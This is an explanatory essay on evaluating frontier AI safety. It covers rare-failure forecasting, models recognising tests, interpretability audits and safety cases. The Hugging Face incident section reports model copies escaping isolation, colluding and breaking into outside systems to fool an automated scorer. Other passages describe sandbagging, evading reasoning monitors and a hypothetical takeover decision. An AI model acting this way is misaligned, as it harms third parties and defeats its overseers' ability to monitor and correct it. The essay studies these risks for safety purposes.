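A test can be more informative if it measures how close each input came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this idea to forecast risks in deployments much larger than their tests. For each query they estimated an elicitation probability, the chance that sending it once produces a given behaviour. A query that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single trial, but its elicitation probability is 0.1%.

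The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as *p* rises. If the highest scores follow a common pattern called a Gumbel tail, they increase by the same amount each time queries become ten times rarer. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to rarer queries.

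In the invented example below, a tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| How rare the query is | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| One in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |

A deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include a query about as risky as the one in the last row, although the riskiest queries in the test almost always failed.

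To check the method, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then tested forecasts made from small samples against larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a generous standard, since a forecast of 2% would pass if the true value were 15%.

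Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computing power to calculate. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would get a harmful reply more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's replies. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as their tests. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion uses would extend the line by a factor of a million. Their results don't show that it stays straight that far.

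Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found a case where the line bends. They applied the forecast to toxic prompts that real users had written, and measured the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a forecast can fail because the highest scores don't follow a straight line, or because the test contains no example of a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million will probably include none, and drawing the line more carefully can't correct for their absence. A deployment of ten billion prompts will include about a hundred of them.

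Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, and they tested it only on new prompts of the same kinds as those used in training. They also warn that a model's risk score might fall without the model becoming safer.

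Other researchers try to produce rare failures more often. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, in which testers make an altered, less safe version of the model and correct for the alteration afterwards. Suppose the altered version gives 100 harmful replies out of 500, and each of them is 2,000 times less likely from the original model. Each reply then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the original's rate is

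(100 × 1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original directly. The method requires access to the model's internal parameters and a reliable judge of harm, and Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses more of the samples to continue half-finished replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event. Both methods estimate the risk from a given prompt, so a developer would still need to know which prompts people will send.

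### Abilities that a test does not bring out

Some tests check whether a model can do something dangerous at all. One success shows that it can, but a failure is inconclusive because the prompt may have been poor, the model may have lacked a tool or enough time, or its training may have taught it to refuse. A hundred independent failed attempts suggest a success rate below about 3% for that prompt, those tools and that time limit, but a better method could succeed far more often.

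Angell and colleagues provide a recent example, although they studied harmful behaviour rather than the limits of what models can do. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse them. When the model gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. A tester who concluded from one refusal that the model couldn't help would have been wrong about most of the requests.

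With so many replies, the automatic judge may have wrongly flagged some as harmful. If it wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests even if every reply was harmless. But when another model, Olmo-3-7B, answered the requests, the same judge flagged harmful replies to only 18% of them, so the judge's mistakes probably don't explain most of the result for Llama.

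Testers can search harder for a rare failure by optimizing the prompts or by training the model to produce it. Jones and colleagues warn that these searches can still miss the failure, because testers may try the wrong kinds of input or stop before finding the best method. An attacker who later finds a better method can use it on the same model.

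## Why good behaviour in tests may not continue in use

The rule of three works only if the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will face in use. Tests of advanced AI rarely are, and running more of the same tests doesn't fix this.

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the situations in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. Suppose an American company builds a machine that reads handwritten postcodes, and tests it on a million American envelopes without an error. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is then three in a million. The company sells the machine in Germany, where many people write a 1 with a long upstroke that makes it look like an American 7, so the machine often misreads codes. The bound was correct, but only for American envelopes. Testing the machine on a hundred German envelopes would probably have exposed the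 fault, which another million American ones would not have done.

Once the company knows about German handwriting, it can collect samples and retrain the machine. But AI developers often can't tell in advance how use will differ from testing, because users think of new tasks, companies connect the model to new tools, and other AI systems start sending it messages.

The postcode machine has no information about whether anyone is testing it. A language model often does, because tests can differ from real requests in their wording or subject. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could affect behaviour. The first is fragility, in which a model relies on a regular feature of the tests and does worse without it, as the machine did without American 1s. The second is strategic dependence, in which a model behaves differently in tests because that serves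 its aims. Nobody can tell the two apart from behaviour in tests alone.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software designed to recognize the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only then. Any number of laboratory tests would have given a clean result, and the deception came out after researchers measured cars on the road. Training could produce the same pattern in an AI system without anyone designing it, if the system's aims differed from the intended ones and behaving well in tests helped it achieve its own aims.

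### What a clean result is worth

A Bayesian calculation shows how much a developer learns from good behaviour. The table uses invented numbers for three kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Probability before the tests | Chance of passing | Probability after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 80% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Misaligned, and misbehaves in tests | 15% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Misaligned, but behaves well in tests | 5% | 100% | 5.9% |

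Each figure in the last column is the probability before the tests, times the chance of passing, divided by the total chance of passing (85.3%). For the last row this is

(5% × 100%) / 85.3% ≈ 5.9%.

The tests were worth running, since they lowered the total probability of misalignment from 20% to about 6%. But they lowered it only for the kind of misalignment that shows up in tests. The probability of the kind that doesn't show up rose slightly, and this kind now makes up nearly all of the remaining risk. Its probability would still be 5.9% after the model passed a thousand more tests.

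This assumes that the system recognizes every test. If it recognized each one only 90% of the time, and misbehaved whenever it didn't, there would be a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 independent tests would expose it. Testers therefore gain a lot by making tests somewhat harder to recognize. A more cautious system, which misbehaved only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it, would be much harder to catch. It would pass all 50 tests, but would also behave well in most of its ordinary use.

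### How well models recognize tests

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to tell tests from real use, which doesn't require consciousness. Needham and colleagues (2025), who were the first to measure it systematically, gave nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

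*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 records. Because the wording of the question affects the score, the researchers chose up to five questions for each model that best brought out its ability. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble the private traffic that companies see. In a separate part of the study, six models mistook records of real coding work for tests about half the time. A model that suspected tests this often, and behaved well whenever it did, would behave well in much of its real use too.

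These scores show what models can do when asked. Researchers also count how often a model mentions a test without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model's safety report) says that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The percentages come from different tests, so only the direction of change is comparable.

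The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). An automated judge flagged a few runs, but people who checked a sample of them found no sabotage. The institute also measured how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of runs without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. Mentioning the possibility doesn't mean that a model believed it was in a test, and models often went on to treat the situation as real.

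Souly and colleagues also tried to make their simulation realistic. On everyday programming tasks, the best model could tell it from the institute's real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were so high. This may be unavoidable, because the researchers wanted to study tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. If models did equally sensitive work in real use, they would presumably suspect a test there too, and the results would carry over better. This can't help a test of whether a model would seize power, because chances to seize power will not be part of normal work.

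### What recognizing a test implies

Evaluation awareness makes it possible for a model to behave well only in tests, but doesn't show that any model does. A learner driver knows when an examiner is in the car, but a careful one drives the same way afterwards. Evaluation awareness is a reason to take the third row of the table above seriously, but it doesn't justify replacing that row's 5% with a particular higher number.

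Experiments show that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites one in which models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. In other studies, including one in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, researchers changed the internal activity associated with recognizing tests, and safety-related behaviour changed too. These findings are a good reason to be suspicious of clean results from a model that often mentions tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

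A model that never mentions a test may still recognize one. Heidari and colleagues examined six models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Each had a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from real chats better than chance, although at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of awareness. The pattern also did little to predict which replies would mention a test. These results show that counting mentions is an unreliable way to measure awareness. They are weak evidence that the models were secretly adjusting to the tests, because the pattern may partly reflect differences in style between chats and test questions.

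Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model might do something harmful because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. So bad behaviour in a test, like good behaviour, is an imperfect guide to behaviour in real use.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It ran the tests on computers it had tried to isolate, and it switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the isolation, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

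OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 copies of the models, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main purpose was apparently to learn how an automated program would score their work, so that they could fool it. They expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had set up no such check. The copies' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined anyway because they expected the work to help the other copies cheat.

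OpenAI's technical report describes several causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and some were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those the copies discussed with one another. Earlier training had also sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by using parts of the computer system they weren't supposed to touch, and this behaviour became more common during training. Finally, the copies' situation differed from their usual training, where they worked together only through an approved tool. This difference is a distribution shift, though the earlier rewards probably made its effects worse.

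The copies misbehaved during a test, and knew it was a test, so the incident is not a simple case of a model behaving well in tests and badly in use. The test was meant to measure their ability to exploit flaws. OpenAI did not build a test of whether they would attack systems outside their task until after the incident. In that new test, such attacks were less than 1% as frequent with the standard instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product as under research conditions. A company that tested only the product version could have concluded that the model was fairly safe while its research department was running the same model under much weaker constraints.

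The incident also isn't evidence of a plan against humans. In every case METR examined where a copy considered altering its records, the aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators did not study whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't run the main model, and relied on AI systems that were often unreliable to analyse about 1,300 very long records. Their findings are strong evidence of what the models did, but much weaker evidence of what the models would do with greater ability.

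### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that developers will have to make AI safe on the "first critical try". His argument has three premises:

1. Safety measures must work when a system first becomes able to take over.
2. No earlier test reproduces that situation.
3. If the measures fail then, nobody can correct the mistake.

Engineers learned to build safer bridges partly by studying the ones that collapsed. If all three premises are true, AI developers can't learn from the failure that matters most, because nobody would be able to use the lesson.

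The first premise is true of any system that reaches that level, although the level depends on both the world's defences and the system's ability. The third nearly follows from the definition of a takeover. Most of the disagreement is about the second. Testers must rely on simulated opportunities to seize power, and a system able to exploit a real one would probably be good at recognizing a simulation.

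Paul Christiano accepts that there is only one critical try, but argues that developers can learn useful things before it. He expects AI's abilities to grow gradually, so a system that can almost take over would closely resemble the first one that can. Weaker systems with the same faults would lie, cheat or try to escape while people can still stop them. Developers could study those failures and test their remedies on many systems before the critical one.

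Early tests have some value, but a small increase in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose that a misaligned system would achieve 20% of its aims by cooperating with people, all of them by taking over, and none if it tried to take over and failed. It would gain on average by trying only if its chance of success were above 20%. If three successive versions had chances of 1%, 10% and 40%, the first two would cooperate and the third would attempt a takeover, with no warning to testers from the earlier versions' behaviour.

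The first version would give a warning if it overestimated its chances, or if its aims were too short-sighted for it to wait. The models that attacked Hugging Face were chasing a test score and left extensive records of their actions. As long as misaligned systems behave like that, developers will get warnings. This reply is much weaker against a patient system that judges its own chances accurately, and more capable systems would tend to judge theirs better.

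Warnings also have to reach people who act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The technical report gives the details. In May, copies of a model in training began leaving messages for one another, and by the end of the month an internal team had noticed both the messages and unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to one of the tests, but those on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, after the copies' activity caused an outage, staff took the affected service offline and repaired the weaknesses they knew about. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day copies had found another way out.

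OpenAI survived the failure, published an account of it and changed its safeguards, which supports the case for gradual learning. But the July repair shows how a developer can fix the fault it has seen without removing the tendency that caused it. Retraining carries a similar risk, because developers who retrain a model until it passes may have removed only the visible signs of misalignment, and the same tests can't show whether they did. Gradual progress gives developers a chance to learn, but the lessons may not hold for the first system able to take over.

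### Looking inside models

Evidence from inside a model might distinguish an aligned system from one that behaves well only in tests, even if its behaviour can't. Volkswagen would not have fooled an inspector who could read and understand its cars' software. Interpretability researchers are trying to understand neural networks in the same way, but so far they can explain few of the numbers inside one.

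To test how well people could audit a model in this way, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams that didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it, using a mixture of interpretability, questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The result is encouraging, and suggests outside auditors need much more access than an ordinary customer has. But the only model they investigated did have a hidden objective, so the exercise couldn't show how often auditors would wrongly conclude that a model has one.

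*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later exercise that included harmless models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to confuse the auditors. A second team had 160 hours of work to identify the two underperformers. It classified only one of the five models correctly, because it caught one underperformer but cleared the other and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would have got two or three right.

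Measurements of internal activity did better than reading the models' answers, but they also raised false alarms. Suppose an audit flags 70% of misaligned systems that behave well in tests, and 20% of aligned ones. For the developer in the earlier example, who still sees a 5.9% chance of hidden misalignment, a clean audit would lower the chance to 2.3%, which no number of further behavioural tests could do. An alarm would raise it to only 18%, so most alarms would be false, and a company under pressure to release its model might start to ignore them. The developer would also need to know that the 70% was right, and auditors can estimate it only from faults that researchers have planted, which may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in training.

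Taylor and colleagues were more successful at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. Training each underperforming model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full ability, although the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. They caution that their artificial examples may have been unusually easy to correct, and that five models in the main exercise and five in a trial were too few to estimate detection rates reliably. The method is also better suited to hidden abilities than to hidden aims, because a tester can write down the correct answer to a chemistry question, but no single example could show that a model would use power well.

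Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, which people or other models can check for signs of misconduct. Reading this reasoning is much easier than interpreting the numbers inside a network. It was essential to METR's investigation, because the copies often wrote plainly that they wanted to cheat. However, the written reasoning may omit some of what influences the answer.

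In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor by reading its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

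These results mainly show what Astra can do when told to avoid detection, not what it does on its own. OpenAI judges it better aligned overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is good news if the flags were equally reliable for both models, but if they depended on the models' written reasoning, some of the decline could be because Astra's misconduct was harder to spot.

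Monitoring could become even less useful if companies adopt designs that let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes experts worried about one such design, the looped transformer. They feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until nobody could read the reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily claiming that it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, because competitors might extend the design further even if OpenAI didn't.

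## How developers argue for safety without proof

Proofs, tests and inspections of a model's internals each leave gaps, so a developer has to combine them and explain why the combined evidence is good enough. Engineers in other industries call such an explanation a **safety case**. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

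Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people, such as nuclear power, aviation and defence. The company that runs a plant or builds an aircraft has to explain why it is safe, and a regulator or customer can reject the explanation. Britain extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models should likewise be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release.

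### How a safety case is built

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is information, such as a test result, that bears on the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence supports it. Evidence rarely supports the top claim directly, so the developer divides that claim into sub-claims small enough to check. A good safety case also records any remaining doubts.

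For the warehouse robot, the top claim might be that it will not touch a person while moving faster than 1 metre per second during a year's use. An invented case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect every person within five metres | 200,000 test approaches without a miss | The testers all wore bright clothing |
| The software orders a stop whenever the sensors detect someone | A formal proof | The proof assumes that the chip works |
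| The brakes stop the robot in time | Brake tests with a full load | The brakes were new |

The robot is safe by this argument only if all three sub-claims are true. If an assessor is 90% confident in each, and the reasons for doubt have nothing to do with one another, confidence in the whole is

90% × 90% × 90% ≈ 73%.

With ten such sub-claims it would be 35%. To be 99% confident in the whole, the assessor would need to be about 99.7% confident in each of the three.

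The sensor and brake tests also share an assumption, because both took place on a dry floor. Water could confuse the sensors with reflections and make the wheels slide. Suppose the floor has an 80% chance of staying dry all year, and the assessor's figures hold only if it does. Confidence in the argument then falls to 80% × 73%, or about 58%. The robot might be safe on a wet floor anyway, but nothing in this case supports that. An assessor who rated each row separately could give all three 90% and miss the shared assumption.

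### Inability, safeguards and trust

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that AI developers could make into a few kinds, and later work still uses them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, list three:

- an **inability argument**: the model lacks the abilities it would need to do the harm;
- a **control argument**: safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model had those abilities;
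- an **alignment argument**: the model is unlikely to attempt the harm.

For a weak model, the easiest safety argument is that it can't do the harm in question. A model that can't write a working program can't break into a bank's computers, whatever its aims. This argument gets weaker as models improve, even while it is still true. If a model fails all ten steps of an attack, the developer has a wide margin of safety. If it completes nine, the developer has to argue that nobody with better tools or more patience will get it through the tenth, and a failed test is poor evidence of that.

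In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic uses as an early warning.

A control argument depends on safeguards that would hold against the model even if it were capable and ill-intentioned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. Alignment matters more later, as people give the model wider access, and the developer then depends more on evidence that the model could distort by recognizing when it is being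 tested.

Each of the three arguments is meant to be enough on its own, so if a developer offers all of them, harm requires all three to fail. But like safeguards, they can fail together. During tests, a model could hide an ability, deliberately fail to escape, and behave well because people were watching, which would undermine the evidence for all three arguments.

Lee and colleagues add comparative arguments, which infer that a system is safe because it is no worse than an existing one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses one. It points out that Opus 5 shows no new worrying alignment properties and is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had rated as posing very low alignment risk. This approach saves a lot of work and is reasonable when the two models are alike, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to the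 assessment of Opus 5.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Engineers usually begin a safety case with a list of hazards. They can start from an accident, such as an engine fire, and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They can also examine how each part could fail. Lee and colleagues explain that this works when engineers have built a system to a precise specification and understand how its parts behave.

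Language models don't meet these conditions. Developers train them with a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what they can do. Their behaviour can change when somebody rewords a prompt or retrains them. When a business builds a product on another company's model, the supplier may also update the model without notice, so that the safety case describes a version no longer in use.

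If OpenAI had written a safety case in June, the document could have thoroughly addressed every hazard the company was testing for and still missed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no test for such attacks until afterwards.

Lee and colleagues recommend updating a safety case continually as people discover new abilities and failures. That is better than writing it once, but it helps only with hazards that somebody discovers in time, and a developer couldn't revise the case after a successful AI takeover.

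### What companies have promised

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework is a policy for managing catastrophic risks in general, whereas a safety case is about one system.

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified yet. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" instead of a measurable limit. For loss of control over AI, companies mostly described research they intended to do rather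 than safeguards they would use.

These scores rate written promises, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The standard is also high for a new industry, because it comes from industries with decades of practice. The weak scores on unknown risks are still worrying, because those risks are where AI differs most from the older industries.

Some companies have since changed their policies. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which provides for a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, objects that the company can change the contents at any time.

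OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further in one respect, because it applies before a model is finished. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Asking for it this early makes sense, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

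*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. A safety case should cover how the company trains the model to be aligned, contains it, and monitors it. The chief scientist, the head of safety, and either the head of research or a vice-president review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause every affected run if somebody finds a problem that invalidates the case.

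Several of these guidelines address what went wrong in the summer, when staff saw a security alert and let the tests continue. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* calls them a good list to aim for, but questions whether following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, partly because they rely on listing the risks.

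### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models from that summer would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic reached nearly the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

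Anthropic bases the rating in its August report on eight claims, which combine all three kinds of argument. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that any severe misalignment it has missed is either very unlikely or limited to certain contexts. It also argues that safeguards would probably stop most of the remaining harm. But if a model had severe hidden misalignment in every context, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so the rating depends heavily on the claim that it hasn't built such a model.

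Anthropic calls a model with hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the particular training these models received, and the results of its alignment tests. It thinks each reason alone makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the reasons can support a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent.

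Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the model has this kind of misalignment, and that each reason alone would cut the odds to a quarter, for a probability of 20%. If all four were independent, the odds would fall to

(1/4)⁴ = 1/256,

a probability of about 0.4%. If all four depended on the same assumption, such as that misalignment leaves signs Anthropic's researchers can recognize, three of them would add nothing and the probability would stay at 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a reader can accept every one of Anthropic's reasons and still be unsure of its conclusion.

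Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or recognize tests more often, and that either could change suddenly as models grow. According to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company also disclosed mistakes, including agents with access to sensitive resources that ran without monitoring or restrictions, and training in which the grading put pressure on models' written reasoning. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting these mistakes, but both weaken its safety case. An unmonitored agent could do harm without being detected, and a model that learns to write reasoning that graders like may stop writing down what it is really doing.

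Critics also complain that words such as "low" are too vague for readers to tell whether the risk has doubled between two reports or grown a hundredfold. A number would be clearer, but it could look more exact than the evidence allows, as many published probabilities of doom do. The better reply is that separate claims let a critic identify the step that fails, which isn't possible with a single number or word.

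### Bias towards the desired conclusion

The people who write a safety case usually work for the company that wants to use the system. Even if they are honest, they may look harder for evidence that the system is safe than for evidence that it isn't.

Safety cases have failed even in industries with far more practice at writing them. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which an independent adviser had approved. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that assumption.

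*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that in some places Anthropic's reassurance "outruns the evidence". It urges caution about the card's "very low" alignment rating because the tests may not measure what they are supposed to, the model may recognize that it is being tested, and the judges are AI models similar to the one they judge. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. An AI judge that shares a model's faults may not recognize them as faults, and the same concern applies to Claude's own review of the August risk assessment, which Anthropic included in the report.

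Commercial pressure can affect testing more directly. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next, reports that two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously and recognizes a need to move faster on security.

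David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* quotes him as saying that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", and he wants them to adopt the rigour of nuclear power plants. This is one person's judgment, but few people are better placed to know how such reports are written.

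OpenAI's guidelines include a dissent report to counter bias. After the training team has written its case, someone from another team writes the report, which looks for flaws in the case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team then has to respond. This should catch some errors the team missed, if the dissenter has enough time and nothing to fear from disagreeing.

People disagree about whether OpenAI's staff feel free to dissent. The company dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the researchers warned the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns.

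### Independent review

Outside reviewers are the obvious check on a company's safety report because they don't need the system to be released. METR has reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports since the pilot. Its staff worked from unredacted reports and other material for *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and, for Opus 4.6, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). They thought the Opus 4.6 report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

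The check on the August misalignment rating was more limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". They could assess whether the evidence supported the conclusions, but not whether Anthropic had gathered it properly. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. According to the commentary *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

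METR had much more access for its work on automated research, including to extensive private data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so outsiders can't tell whether they would agree with METR's.

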